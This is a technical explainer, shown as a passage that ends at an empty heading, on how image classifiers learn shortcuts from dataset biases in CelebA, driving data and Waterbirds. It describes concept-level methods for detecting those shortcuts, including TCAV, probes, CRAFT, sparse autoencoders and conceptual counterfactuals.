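# Using concept-level explanations to find shortcuts and dataset biases in image classifiers, with examples from faces and driving

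## How image classifiers learn shortcuts from their training data

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "blond" and "not blond" or "waterbird" and "landbird". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from examples rather than follow handwritten rules. Developers collect many images, attach the right answer to each (its label), and run a training procedure that adjusts the network's numerical weights until its answers match the labels as often as possible.

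An image classifier is trained only to match the labels, so it can learn to give right answers for reasons its developers didn't intend. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) recounts a well-known case in which a classifier appeared to recognise cows well but failed on cows away from pasture. Most cows in its training photographs stood on grass, so it had learned to use grass as evidence of a cow. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. Concept-level explanation is a family of methods for finding shortcuts and describing them in terms a person can check, such as "grass", "eyeglasses" or "a car in the left lane".

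An attribute is any property of an image that a person could label, such as blond hair, glasses or a wet road. Usually one attribute is the label that the classifier has to predict, and the others are also present in the image. Internal activations are the numbers that a network's layers compute between the pixels and the answer. Early layers tend to respond to edges and colours, and later ones to larger patterns. The final layer turns the last set of activations into a score for each category.

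### Correlation, bias and shortcut

The problem has many names, including "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading people's faces. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that research groups using different names for it mostly cite their own circle. Steinmann and colleagues (2024) give the most careful definitions, in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. They define a task as a mapping from input features to a target feature, where only some of the input features are relevant to solving the task as intended. A correlation between the target and any other input feature is spurious, even if the correlation is perfect.

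Whether a cue is spurious depends on what people decide the label means, so nobody can identify spurious cues from the data alone. If the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds by their bodies, the water behind the bird is a spurious cue. But the water would be relevant and the plumage spurious if the task were to sort birds by habitat, even though the photographs and their statistics would be the same.

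Some spurious correlations exist in the world, since waterbirds do spend more time on water. Others come from how the images were collected, as when every waterbird photograph in a collection carries a photographer's signature and no landbird photograph does. Dataset bias is whatever in the collecting or labelling creates such correlations or leaves some combinations of attributes rare. Many papers use "dataset bias" for the correlation itself. The distinction is useful because different sampling can remove a bias, but a correlation that exists in the world will reappear in every representative sample.

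A shortcut is a property of a trained model. The correlation between grass and cows is in the photographs whether or not anyone trains a network on them, and it becomes a shortcut only when a network uses grass in its decisions. Two networks trained on the same images can differ in whether they do this. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under changed conditions. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) point out in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that other researchers define it by the lack of a causal link to the label or by how easily an adversary can disturb it. The choice of definition hardly matters for grass and cows, because the link is not causal and relying on it also fails when the cow is on a beach.

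Standard training minimises the average error over all the images without specifying which features to use, so a network can learn to recognise cows by the grass around them. When an easy feature and a hard one both predict the label, the network often learns the easy one first. Li and colleagues show this on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits tinted so that colour goes with the digit's class. Their network learned colour rapidly at the start, and the digit itself became dominant only later. Steinmann and colleagues observe that when the relevant feature is noisier than the spurious one, the spurious one can be the better predictor on the data at hand. Large networks can also memorise the few exceptions, such as cows on beaches, one by one, and then nothing in training pushes them to learn what cows look like.

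### Why ordinary testing misses shortcuts

Developers measure a classifier's accuracy on images held back from training, usually chosen at random. This can expose a network that has merely memorised its training set, but it misses shortcuts because a random split leaves the same correlations in both the training and test images.

Geirhos and colleagues illustrated the difficulty by training a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. All three give equal accuracy on held-out images with the same layout, so testing on such images cannot show which rule the network learned. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, accuracy fell to chance,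 which showed that the network had learned position.

Real benchmarks have the same weakness. Validation and test images often contain the same spurious correlations as the training images, so, as Delzer and Bender warn, average accuracy overestimates how well a model will do elsewhere. The usual remedy is to stop averaging. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the images into groups, one for each combination of a label *y* and an attribute *a* that they suspect of being spurious. With two labels and two attribute values there are four groups. Each group *g* has its own accuracy, and overall accuracy is their average weighted by size:

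$$\text{overall accuracy} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\,\text{acc}(g), \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\ \text{acc}(g)$$

Here *n* is the number of test images and *n_g* is the number in group *g*. The classifier can get almost every image in a group wrong while barely changing the sum if that group's weight is tiny.

The standard example uses CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs. The classifier predicts whether a person's hair is blond, and the suspected shortcut is gender, which CelebA records as a single yes-or-no label, "male". *ExMap* (2024) lists the counts.

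| Group | Training images | Test images | Share of test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 71,629 | 9,767 | 48.9% |
| Men, not blond | 66,874 | 7,535 | 37.7% |
| Women, blond | 22,880 | 2,480 | 12.4% |
| Men, blond | 1,387 | 180 | 0.9% |
| Total | 162,770 | 19,962 | |

About 24% of the women in the training images are blond, compared with 2% of the men. A network that detects a male face can therefore label the image "not blond" and be right 98% of the time without using the hair. If a classifier mislabels 60% of the blond men in the test set, it makes 108 errors in 19,962 images, which lowers its overall accuracy by 0.54 percentage points. Even a classifier that labeled every man "not blond" would lose only 0.9 points.

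Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common type of image network, in the ordinary way. On new faces, its accuracy was 94.8% on average but only 41.1% on its worst group. If it had done as well on that group as on everyone else, the average would have risen to about 95.3%, a difference few people would think worth investigating. The network got at least 99.9% of the training images right in every group, so it had fitted the rare cases but learned little from them that carried over to new faces.

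Worst-group accuracy has limits. With 180 images, a figure like 41% has a margin of error of about seven points either way. Labelling mistakes can also distort the results for a small group: if annotators had wrongly marked 1% of the dark-haired men as blond, about 75 of the 180 images would be there in error. More fundamentally, a low score does not identify its cause. The network may use gender, but blond men's hair may also be shorter and darker on average, or there may have been too few examples to learn from. To show that gender is a shortcut, researchers have to establish that the network's answer depends on it. The measure also works only for attributes that somebody has already thought of and labelled. When the attribute is gender or skin colour, the gap between groups is also a matter of fairness.

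### The datasets

*Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014) introduced CelebA. According to MMLAB's project page, *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, it contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "eyeglasses", "gray hair", "young" and "attractive". Liu and colleagues split the photographs by person, so a network cannot score well on the test set by recognising faces it has seen. But the test set still has correlations between attributes similar to those in the training set. For example, blond men are 0.85% of the training images and 0.90% of the test images.

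Liu and colleagues report only that a professional company labelled CelebA. *Fairness GAN* (2018) quotes a fuller description of the annotators as 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30, recruited in mainland China. So the "young" label reflects what people in their twenties consider young, and a classifier trained on it learns their judgement along with whatever else correlates with it in the data.

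The reliability of CelebA's labels depends heavily on the attribute. For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently label the same 1,000 CelebA images. The two labellers disagreed on 3 images for eyeglasses and 23 for male, but on 101 for blond hair, 169 for young and 377 for attractive. Only 12 of the 40 attributes reached 95% agreement. Wu and colleagues then checked CelebA's own values for those 12 and found that 43% of the images marked "bald" were wrong, compared with 3% of those marked "eyeglasses". An experiment about eyeglasses therefore uses more reliable labels than one about blond hair, although researchers favour blond hair as a test.

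CelebA also contains many spurious correlations besides the famous one. Men appear in 42% of its training images, but *SwordBench* (2026) finds them in 79% of the images with eyeglasses, 85% of those with grey hair and 99.76% of those with a necktie. For moustaches the figure is 99.96%, so only about three moustached faces in the training set lack the label "male". A test could still expose a moustache classifier that relied on "male", because more than 6,900 test images show men without a moustache, and such a classifier would tend to wrongly detect moustaches in them. Moustached faces without the label "male" are too rare in CelebA to give a reliable accuracy figure.

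The basic driving dataset is BDD100K, from the University of California, Berkeley (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018). It contains 100,000 videos, each 40 seconds long, from more than 50,000 rides, mostly in populous parts of the United States such as New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. Drivers uploaded the videos. The researchers split them into 70,000 for training, 10,000 for validation and 20,000 for testing. They tagged one frame from each video with the weather, type of scene and time of day, and added annotations for ten tasks, including finding objects and lane markings.

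The tags allow a simple check on how much the choice of training images matters. Yu and colleagues trained one object detector on 30,000 daytime images and another on 30,000 images from other times of day. The daytime detector had an average precision of 30.6 out of 100 on daytime scenes and 23.6 on scenes from other times. The second detector reached only 25.3 on those other scenes, so most of the seven-point gap probably reflects the difficulty of dark scenes rather than a dependence on daylight. Without such a comparison, a drop in performance under new conditions is weak evidence of a shortcut.

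Most work on explaining driving decisions uses BDD-OIA (for "object induced actions"), a smaller dataset derived from BDD100K. In *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020) selected 22,924 five-second clips from BDD100K with at least five pedestrians or cyclists and more than five vehicles. Crowd workers then marked which of four actions were admissible: move forward, stop or slow down, turn left, turn right. Several actions can be admissible at once, so a classifier predicts yes or no for each one separately. The workers also chose from 21 reasons, such as "traffic light is green". For turns, the reasons explain why the action is *not* possible, such as "obstacles on the right lane". Because BDD100K contains few turns, Xu and colleagues grouped lane changes with turns, so "turn right" can also mean changing to the right lane.

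Those choices are dataset biases in the sense given above, though deliberate ones. BDD-OIA scenes contain 8.0 pedestrians on average, compared with 1.2 in BDD100K, so the correlations in BDD-OIA are those of crowded streets. Later researchers often keep only the last frame of each clip. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 22,835 such images, split into 16,028 for training, 2,259 for validation and 4,548 for testing. The reasons in the labels are not always right. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows a scene labelled "traffic light is green" with no traffic light in view. Even a correct reason explains the human's choice and is not evidence that a network trained on the action labels uses the same reason.

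Nobody knows beforehand which correlations in face and street images a network has turned into shortcuts, so researchers usually also test a new method on Waterbirds. This dataset has a planted shortcut, the background, which was created on purpose so that researchers know what a detection method should find. Sagawa and colleagues made it by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. In the training set they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so only 56 of the 4,795 images show waterbirds on land. In the test set they split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. Ordinary training gave 97.3% average accuracy, with each combination of bird and background weighted by its share of the training data, but only 60.0% on the worst combination. The planted shortcut is artificial, however, because a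 pasted background is a large and clearly separate part of the picture, unlike gender in a face.

### What a heat map leaves out

Heat maps, also called saliency or attribution maps, are the most familiar way to look for a shortcut without guessing it first. A heat map scores each pixel by how much it contributed to the network's answer and colours the image accordingly. Heat maps have revealed real shortcuts, including a popular example cited by Delzer and Bender in which a classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. This kind of shortcut is easy to identify from a heat map because the bright patch lies over the tag.

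Heatmaps are hard to interpret when several properties occur in the same part of an image. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) gives the example of bird species. The heatmaps usually highlight the head or upper body whichever species the network predicts, so they look almost identical, and a reader can only guess whether the network used colour, texture or the shape of a body part. The problem is at least as bad for faces, where heat over the hair and forehead fits equally well with a network that uses hair colour, hair length, age or gender. In a street scene, heat on a car in the left lane doesn't show whether the car's presence or its brake lights mattered.

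*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced a concept-level method called TCAV, tested whether people can tell from heat maps what a network relies on. The researchers trained networks on pictures with captions written into them and varied how often the caption was wrong, so they could establish whether each network relied more on the caption or the object. They then showed heat maps to 50 people and asked which of the two mattered more. People answered correctly 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

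That study was small, with three kinds of object and two kinds of heat map. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of the research on human users, is somewhat more favourable to heat maps. It concludes that they do not improve people's performance in general but can help when an AI system's errors have a cause tied to a location. They are of little use alone when knowing which part of an image mattered does not tell a person what about it mattered, and the review suggests combining them with concept-based methods. Heat maps can therefore help with the copyright tag, but would not be enough alone for most of what might go wrong with a classifier of hair colour or age.

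A concept-level explanation names the property a classifier relies on, typically in a form such as "the answer 'old' depends on eyeglasses". A person specifies the concept, here eyeglasses, in words or with a handful of example images. A reader can then decide whether glasses are part of what "old" means, and a researcher can test the claim by adding glasses to faces or removing them and recording what the classifier does. These explanations miss a shortcut if it matches no concept on the list and no method has discovered it automatically.

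Explanations can also be local or global. A local explanation accounts for one decision on one image, for example that the model classified a man as "old" because of his glasses. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general. Heat maps are local. *Concept Embedding Analysis*, a 2022 review of concept methods, contrasts them with matching a concept to a pattern in the model's internal activations, which is global because the same pattern represents the concept in every image. One photograph in which glasses changed the model's answer shows that the model can use this shortcut, but not how often it does. A global finding can hide a strong effect in one group of faces if it averages over all faces.

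Some recent methods try to show both which concepts matter to a classifier and where they appear in an image. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) finds the concepts that matter for a class, then draws a separate heat map for each to show where it appears and how it contributes to the prediction. Concept-based methods must first locate concepts inside the network, and finding one there shows only that the network encodes it, not that its predictions rely on it.

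## Finding concepts inside a network and ranking the likely shortcuts

If a network layer computes 512 activations for each image, each image is a point in a 512-dimensional space. A concept vector is a direction in that space that researchers take to represent a concept, such as eyeglasses. The further an image's activations extend in that direction, the more strongly the layer encodes eyeglasses in that image.

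The chosen layer divides the network into two parts. The lower part, *g*, turns an image *x* into activations *a* = *g*(*x*), and the upper part, *h*, turns those activations into a score for each class. A concept vector describes *a*, but whether the classifier relies on the concept depends on *h*.

Researchers mainly obtain concept vectors in three ways: from example images, by factorizing the activations of image patches, or by training a sparse autoencoder.

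### Learning a concept from example images

In TCAV, as described in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, a person picks a concept, such as "striped", and collects a set of pictures that show it and a second set of random pictures. The person runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer, then trains a linear classifier, usually called a probe, to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector *v_C* is the unit vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side. The pictures need not come from the network's training data, and the method doesn't change the network.

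The next step is to measure whether the concept affects a class, say "zebra". Let *h_k* be the network's score for class *k*. TCAV shifts an image's activations by a tiny amount ε along the concept vector and measures how fast the score changes. This is a directional derivative:

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(g(x) + \epsilon v_C) - h_k(g(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(g(x)) \cdot v_C$$

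A positive value means that a little more "striped" would raise the zebra score for this image. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images *X_k* for which the value is positive:

$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

If the derivative is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. A score near 0.5 indicates no consistent relation, and a low score means the concept tends to lower the class score. The formula counts only signs, so a high TCAV score is evidence of a consistent direction of influence but not of a large effect. A concept that raises every zebra score by a tiny amount gets 1.0, the same as one that determines every answer.

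Any two sets of pictures produce some vector, even if both sets are random. To guard against meaningless vectors, the researchers repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random pictures each time. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the scores differ from 0.5, and halve the usual significance threshold because they test two hypotheses. In one layer of a widely used network, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but the researchers discarded it because it failed the test.

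The researchers applied TCAV to two networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. "Female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and a concept of race mattered for "ping-pong ball", although neither network had gender or race among its categories. Thirty pictures per concept were enough to show that arms mattered for "dumbbell". In the experiment with written captions, the researchers also tested each network on pictures without captions to measure how much it depended on them. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. For taxis, the object mattered more than the caption in all four networks, while for cucumbers the balance shifted with how often the captions were wrong. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from four networks and a very conspicuous shortcut.

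TCAV can find a shortcut only if a person has already thought of it and found pictures of it. The vector also has to represent that concept alone, which the significance test cannot check. If every picture of glasses shows an old man, 500 repetitions will consistently produce a vector for old men in glasses.

### Probes can learn shortcuts too

Researchers commonly judge a concept vector by how accurately its probe recognises the concept in new pictures. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed that a probe can be accurate while relying on cues other than the concept itself. They studied 148 kinds of object in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For "horse", they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then ran it on more images without horses until it had wrongly labelled 50 of them "horse", and trained a second probe to tell those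 50 from other images without horses.

The second probe's training set contained no horses, but probes trained this way still averaged 74% accuracy on the original task across the 148 concepts, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two kinds of vector also pointed in similar directions. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.62. Vectors for sinks and toilets, which often share a room, had a similarity of only 0.44.

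Some of that overlap may come from the objects themselves rather than the scenery. False alarms for "horse" may well include cows, which also have four legs and a tail. So the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random scenes that lacked the concept, and they call accuracy on these images "hard accuracy". They also measured how much of each probe's positive evidence came from inside the object's outline.

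| How the researchers trained the probe | Ordinary accuracy | Hard accuracy | Evidence inside the outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Standard, pooled over positions | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| With object outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| With object outlines, pooled over positions | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

With random backgrounds, the standard probes did little better than guessing. The fall from 83% to 55% probably overstates their dependence on background, because pasted scenes are unnatural and may disturb the activations so much that no linear probe could do well. The last column avoids this problem by using unaltered images. In those images, about five-sixths of the standard probe's evidence lay outside the object.

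A probe is itself a small image classifier, so it can learn shortcuts for the same reason other classifiers do. Each probe here had 100 training images and far more activations than that as inputs. All 148 concepts were perfectly separable in the training images, so many boundaries fitted equally well, and training did not favour one based on the horse over one based on the pasture.

The table includes two of the proposed remedies. Pooling adds up each type of feature over all positions in the image, so the probe cannot weight the same feature differently in different places. Training with outlines (segmentation masks) rewards the probe for responding where the object is. This helps most on the hard images, but it lowers ordinary accuracy and requires someone to draw the outlines. It also makes no sense for a concept without a location, such as "young". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found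 that more example images helped standard probes as well. They also recommend mapping where each probe finds its evidence. Their maps showed that probes for "building" often responded to the top corners of the picture, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. None of the probes aligned fully with its concept.

Most of the CelebA faces with eyeglasses are men's, so a probe trained on randomly chosen pictures with and without glasses can partly learn to detect men. A TCAV test might then indicate that a classifier relies on glasses when it relies on gender. Using equal numbers of men and women in each set of pictures would remove this confusion, but not confusion from other attributes that nobody thought to balance.

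### Factorizing the activations of image patches

Other methods discover concepts without being told what to look for. *CRAFT* (2022) does this by cutting images into patches and running each patch through the network. The activations form a table *A* with one row for each patch. CRAFT approximates this table as the product of two smaller ones that contain no negative numbers:

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\| A - U W^{\top} \|_F^2$$

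The expression adds up the squared differences between the original table and its approximation. Each column of *W* is a concept vector, and each row of *U* gives the amount of every concept in one patch. A patch of lakeshore might be 0.8 of "water" plus 0.3 of "reeds". Because the entries of *U* and *W* cannot be negative, concepts cannot cancel each other out, and they often resemble recognisable parts of a scene. The activations must also be non-negative, which *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes is true for any network that uses ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

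To describe a new image, CRAFT keeps the concept vectors fixed and finds the non-negative amount of each concept that together best reproduce the image's activations. A person names each concept by looking at the patches where it is strongest. When a concept seems to mix several things, applying the same procedure at an earlier layer can split it into finer concepts, which is why the method's full name includes the word "recursive".

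The user supplies images and chooses a layer, a patch size and the number of concepts. Nobody has to label concepts, but these choices affect which ones are found. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, varied them on datasets with planted shortcuts. On Waterbirds, patches about 50 pixels wide and at least ten concepts worked best, and reliably produced a concept consisting mostly of background. On Colored MNIST, too few concepts left colour without its own vector, and too many probably spread it over several. The method cannot find an attribute that is absent from the images. A patch also cannot show a property that depends on the whole picture, which is a serious limitation for faces.

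### Sparse autoencoders

Factorization as Vitry and colleagues use it yields about ten concepts per class, while a sparse autoencoder can yield thousands. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that so many are useful because networks appear to encode more concepts than they have dimensions, as overlapping directions. A single activation then takes part in many concepts and is hard to interpret alone.

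A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train separately on the activations of the large one. It rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few features from a big dictionary, then tries to rebuild the original list from them. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) describes the common "top-k" version, which amounts to:

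$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\, a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here *a* is the original list, *z* holds one value for each dictionary feature, and *â* is the reconstruction. The *b* terms are constants learned in training. The dictionary has more features than *a* has numbers. The top-k rule keeps the *k* largest values in *z* and sets the rest to zero. If *k* is 2 and the values are 3.1, 0.2, 1.7, 0.9 and 2.4, the rule keeps only 3.1 and 2.4. Training minimises the squared difference between *a* and *â*, so the autoencoder learns features that can describe an image well using only a few of them. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is the concept vector for one feature.

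Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on language models, image networks and driving planners. The user needs a large number of activations and has to choose the dictionary size and *k*. The user must then work out what thousands of unnamed features represent, usually by looking at the images that activate each one most.

The best-known fault is the dead feature, one that never becomes active on any input. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that up to 90% of features in autoencoders trained on language-model activations were dead when nothing was done to prevent it. It reduced this to 7% in its largest autoencoder, which had 16 million features, by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones missed. Under the top-k rule, a feature can also be dead because its value,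 though positive on many images, is never among the *k* largest. A search for shortcuts among the live features could therefore miss a faintly encoded attribute.

### Ranking concepts by the classifier's mistakes

Some concepts a classifier relies on are legitimate, such as stripes for recognizing zebras. Vitry and colleagues look for shortcuts by asking which concepts would have to appear or disappear for the classifier's mistakes to be corrected.

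Suppose a classifier uses both the bird and the background to recognise waterbirds. When it misclassifies a waterbird as a landbird, the label is right, so the bird is in the picture and the water is probably missing. When it misclassifies a landbird as a waterbird, the picture has no waterbird in it, so water probably caused the mistake. A shortcut should therefore tend to be absent from the first kind of mistake and present in the second.

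The method needs a trained classifier and a set of held-out images with ordinary class labels, which the researchers call the audit set. It doesn't need labels for the background or any other suspected shortcut. For each class *y* it works as follows.

1. Collect the audit images that the classifier assigns to class *y*, cut them into patches and factorize the activations as CRAFT does. This gives the class its concept vectors.
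2. Collect the false negatives, which are images of class *y* that the classifier put elsewhere, and the false positives, which are images of other classes that it put in *y*.
3. For each of these mistakes, compute the loss *L*, the measure of error used in training, and take one step that reduces it. The step changes the image's activations and leaves the network's weights alone:

$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L(h(a), y_i)$$

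4. Set any negative numbers in *a'* to zero, then work out the amounts of each concept before and after the step. A concept counts as active if its amount is above zero.
5. For each concept *k*, compute how often the step switched it on in false negatives and off in false positives, and average the two figures.

In step 3, *y_i* is the image's correct label and *d* is the size of the step. Write *I_k*(*a*) = 1 if concept *k* is active in *a* and 0 if it is not. The scores are then:

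$$E_{\text{FN}} = \frac{1}{|\text{FN}|}\sum_{i \in \text{FN}} \big[I_k(a_i') - I_k(a_i)\big], \qquad E_{\text{FP}} = \frac{1}{|\text{FP}|}\sum_{i \in \text{FP}} \big[I_k(a_i) - I_k(a_i')\big]$$

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(E_{\text{FN}} + E_{\text{FP}})$$

*S* is 1 if the step always adds the concept to false negatives and always removes it from false positives. Vitry and colleagues flag a concept as a likely shortcut when *S* is above 0.55.

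In an invented example, a layer has only two activations, one for "water" and one for "webbed feet". The classifier computes 2 × water + 1 × feet − 1.5 and predicts "waterbird" if the result is positive, so water has twice the weight of feet.

A landbird over a lake has activations (1, 0) for water and feet. Its score is 0.5, and the classifier wrongly answers "waterbird", with a probability of 0.62. For this kind of classifier, the gradient of the loss is that probability times the weights, or 0.62 × (2, 1) = (1.24, 0.62). A step of size *d* = 1 gives (−0.24, −0.62), which becomes (0, 0) once negative numbers are set to zero, so the step has switched water off.

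A waterbird in a forest has activations (0, 1) and a score of −0.5, so the classifier wrongly labels it "landbird". The step adds (1.24, 0.62), which gives (1.24, 1.62) and switches water on. The amount for feet also rises, but the method doesn't count that change because feet were already on.

Suppose the audit set contains ten false negatives and five false positives like these, with a few variations:

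| Concept | False negatives where the step switches it on | False positives where the step switches it off | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 8 of 10 | 5 of 5 | (0.8 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.9 |
| Webbed feet | 2 of 10 | 1 of 5 | (0.2 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.2 |

Water scores well above the threshold and webbed feet score well below it. But feet score low only because they are visible in most of the misclassified waterbirds, a condition the method relies on. If most of those birds were swimming with their feet out of sight, the step would also switch feet on, and the method would flag a valid feature. It detects features that tend to be missing or misplaced in the classifier's mistakes, and not all of these are shortcuts.

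The method also needs misclassified images. A very accurate classifier produces few, and an audit set with the same correlations as the training data has few waterbirds on land that could expose the shortcut. Vitry and colleagues suggest collecting deliberately difficult images in such cases.

### How well the ranking matches the known shortcuts

Waterbirds allows a fairly direct check because researchers know which pixels belong to the bird. For each concept, Vitry and colleagues measured the share of background pixels in the patches that activated it most. This share averaged more than 80% for concepts with *S* above 0.55. They chose that threshold after seeing this relation, so its success on Waterbirds is partly due to that choice.

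They also tested whether each concept was active in the same images as the known attribute, using the Matthews correlation coefficient. This measures agreement between two yes-or-no variables, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. They ignored the coefficient's sign, trained each classifier ten times and averaged over the statistically significant pairs.

| Dataset and known attribute | Concepts flagged per classifier | Mean correlation, flagged concepts | Mean correlation, other concepts |
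|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: land or water background | 4.3 | 0.389 | 0.154 |
| CelebA: gender, in a classifier of blond hair | 3.2 | 0.163 | 0.124 |

On Waterbirds the ranking clearly works, although 0.389 is a moderate correlation. It may be no higher partly because a single background concept covers only some backgrounds. An automatic labelling program labelled the patches for one landbird concept "bamboo" and those for one waterbird concept "wave" and "sea". Rarer concepts appeared in only some of the ten runs, so someone auditing a single classifier could easily miss them. Autumn leaves appeared in about half of the runs and coastlines in about a fifth.

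On CelebA, the flagged concepts were barely more related to gender than the others, and no concept's correlation with it exceeded 0.4. Vitry and colleagues attribute this to the patch size. The background of a bird picture fills whole patches, but gender shows in many parts of a face, and a patch of 50 pixels holds only one of them. The flagged concepts were hair texture, lips and facial hair, eye make-up, foreheads and hairlines, and dark backgrounds (which had a correlation of 0.318 with gender). The researchers add that the scarcity of blond faces may have worsened the results.

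A weak correlation with gender doesn't prove that these concepts are harmless. The classifier may rely directly on long hair or eye make-up, which differ between men and women without matching the "male" label exactly. Suppressing the flagged concepts improved accuracy on the worst group. However, one concept flagged for "blond" showed long blond hair and one flagged for "not blond" showed only dark hair, even though hair colour is what the label describes. The invented example suggests how this could happen. If a man's blond hair is short or dimly lit, the "blond hair" concept may be inactive in his picture, and correcting the mistake activates it. A person looking at the patches cannot tell whether such a concept stands for colour, length or both.

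The method can also raise false alarms. On Colored MNIST, Vitry and colleagues trained some networks on digits whose colours were unrelated to their class. The ranking still flagged between 1.4 and 2.1 concepts per network on average, though these had almost no correlation with colour. No concept in these networks scored above 0.7, so a higher threshold would have avoided the false alarms but missed more real shortcuts. In networks that had learned colour, the ranking also missed the digit nine, which was grey, and never flagged a concept for it. The researchers suspect that the networks treated grey as the default and hardly encoded it.

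### Explaining a mistake with a bank of named concepts

The gradient step in Vitry and colleagues' method can go in any direction, and a person has to interpret the concepts afterwards. In *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022) instead start by building a bank of named concepts, then look for the smallest combination of them that would correct a mistake. If a model misclassifies a zebra as an African hunting dog, the explanation might be "more stripes, fewer polka dots".

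Their bank began with 170 concepts, including objects, settings, textures and image qualities such as blur. They trained a probe for each on 100 pictures with the concept and 100 without, much as in TCAV. For a misclassified image with activations *a* and correct label *y*, they search for a weight *w_i* for each concept:

$$\min_{w}\ L\Big(y,\ h\big(a + \textstyle\sum_i w_i \tilde{c}_i\big)\Big) + \alpha |w|_1 + \beta |w|_2 \qquad \text{with } w_i^{\min} \le w_i \le w_i^{\max}$$

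The first term pushes the prediction toward the right answer, and the other two keep the weights small and mostly zero, so that the explanation stays short. Each vector *c̃_i* is scaled so that one unit equals the largest amount of that concept in its example pictures. The limits on *w_i* keep the explanation realistic. For example, they prevent the search from adding snow to a picture that already contains it, removing snow that isn't there, or adding more snow than any example contains.

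To test this, Abid and colleagues created 20 classifiers of five animals, each with a different planted shortcut. In one, every training picture of a dog also showed snow. That classifier recognised 76% of dogs with snow but only 12% without. For each classifier, the researchers took 50 misclassified images and checked whether the planted concept was among the top three explanations. It was for 95% of the images on average. With a control classifier trained on the same animals without planted shortcuts, the figure was 4%, so the method was mostly responding to the classifier and not merely to the absence of snow in the picture.

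Two results in the control were exceptions to its average. Even without a planted shortcut, "water" was among the top explanations for 66% of the bird images and "horse" for 50% of the dog images. The training pictures may have contained a weak correlation by chance, or the vectors for "bird" and "water" may overlap.

A simpler version, which added one concept at a time at full strength, reached 91%. TCAV's directional derivative reached only 0.3% when applied to single images. TCAV was not designed for single images, but the difference suggests that adding a realistic amount of a concept is far more informative here than making an infinitesimal change.

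The method's weak point is its concept bank. When Abid and colleagues removed "snow" from the bank, the top explanations for the dog classifier became "mountain", "car", "dog", "minibike" and "headlight". Only "mountain" hints much at snow. For dogs with beds, the substitutes were more helpful, with "sofa", "bedclothes" and "headboard" all in the top five. The researchers also kept any concept whose probe was at least 70% accurate, and 168 of the 170 passed. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' probes averaged 74% accuracy without any examples of their concept, so the 70% threshold offers little protection against a vector with the wrong meaning.

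### Naming shortcuts from a classifier's weights

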